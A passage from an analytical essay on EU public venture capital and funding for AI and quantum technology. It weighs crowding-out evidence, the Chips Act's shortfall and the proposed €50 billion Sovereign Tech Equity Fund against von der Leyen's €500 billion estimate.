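Evidence on public venture capital is more encouraging, with one serious exception. Brander, Du and Hellmann's *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (2015) found that, across 25 countries, companies with both public and private investors raised more money than those with private investors only, and markets with more public venture capital had more venture capital overall. Promising companies may simply attract both kinds of investor, but public money didn't seem to drive private money away.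 It apparently did in Canada, where Cumming and MacIntosh's *Crowding Out Private Equity* (2006) found that funds with generous tax subsidies displaced other investors so strongly that they may have reduced the total supply of venture capital.

Programme design probably explains much of the difference. The subsidised Canadian funds could outbid private funds for the same companies. A European fund that invests alongside private investors on the same terms, in rounds too large for them to fill alone, is less likely to cause this problem. It would still have to turn down companies that private investors were willing to finance fully, even though backing them would make its results look good.

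*Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026) argues that the EU usually meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and misses them when it relies on private money. The European Chips Act fits this pattern. It aimed for Europe to make 20 percent of the world's chips by 2030, but the Commission controlled only about 5 percent of the expected funding. In 2025 the Court of Auditors judged the target very unlikely to be met, and Intel cancelled a planned €30 billion factory in Germany. One programme doesn't prove a rule, but this one suggests that the EU shouldn't count on private money before investors have committed it.

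On this evidence, the fourth premise is plausible for well-designed co-investment and for advance orders. A multiple of four is possible, but the EU shouldn't plan on it. Metsola said that, "by some estimates", Europeans get three euros back for each euro in the budget, but that figure concerns the benefits of EU spending in general, so it doesn't help assess the premise.

### The €500 billion estimate and the new equity fund

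Von der Leyen's estimate of at least €500 billion is ten times the public sum in the example. The first reports from Dublin differed on what the estimate covers, and B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026) gives another version, in which the whole amount is for computing power.

Spread over the seven years of the next budget, €500 billion would be about €71 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of the EU's GDP. If private investors put in four euros for each public euro, the public share would be €100 billion. That is almost twice what the Commission proposed for all digital technology, and around half of the whole Competitiveness Fund in Costa's draft. Unless leaders reverse their recent cuts, national governments or the European Investment Bank would therefore have to provide much of that public share.

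In Dublin, von der Leyen promised an ambitious financing proposal for the next leaders' meeting, according to Xinhua. On 25 November, the day before that meeting, the Commission announced the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which seems to be at least part of what she promised. The fund would buy stakes in European companies working on AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies. *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the public money would come from the EU, member states and the European Investment Bank. Stanciuc reports that the fund would total €50 billion. The European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* gives no sum and says only that the proposed Quantum Act "lays the groundwork" for the fund.

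The fund is meant for investments that are too large for existing schemes. EU money can already reach companies through the European Innovation Council, which invests up to €30 million at a time, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which invests up to €300 million, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026). The Scaleup Europe Fund could in principle provide the €200 million that the company in Lisbon needed. A developer seeking €3 billion, as Mistral did in September, would need a larger fund.

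It isn't clear whether the €50 billion is all public money. If it is, and it attracts four times as much from private investors, the total matches the €250 billion in the example. If it already includes private money at that ratio, only €10 billion of it would be public. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, called €50 billion a "starting point", and Macron supports it, but the final size depends on the budget talks.

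Governments and Parliament also still have to pass the Quantum Act. Even if they pass it quickly, the fund would only partly meet the letter's third demand, because AI companies would compete for its money with quantum companies and others. It would help most with the shortage of late-stage capital, which founders complain about most, and do little for research or for the many European firms that don't yet use AI.
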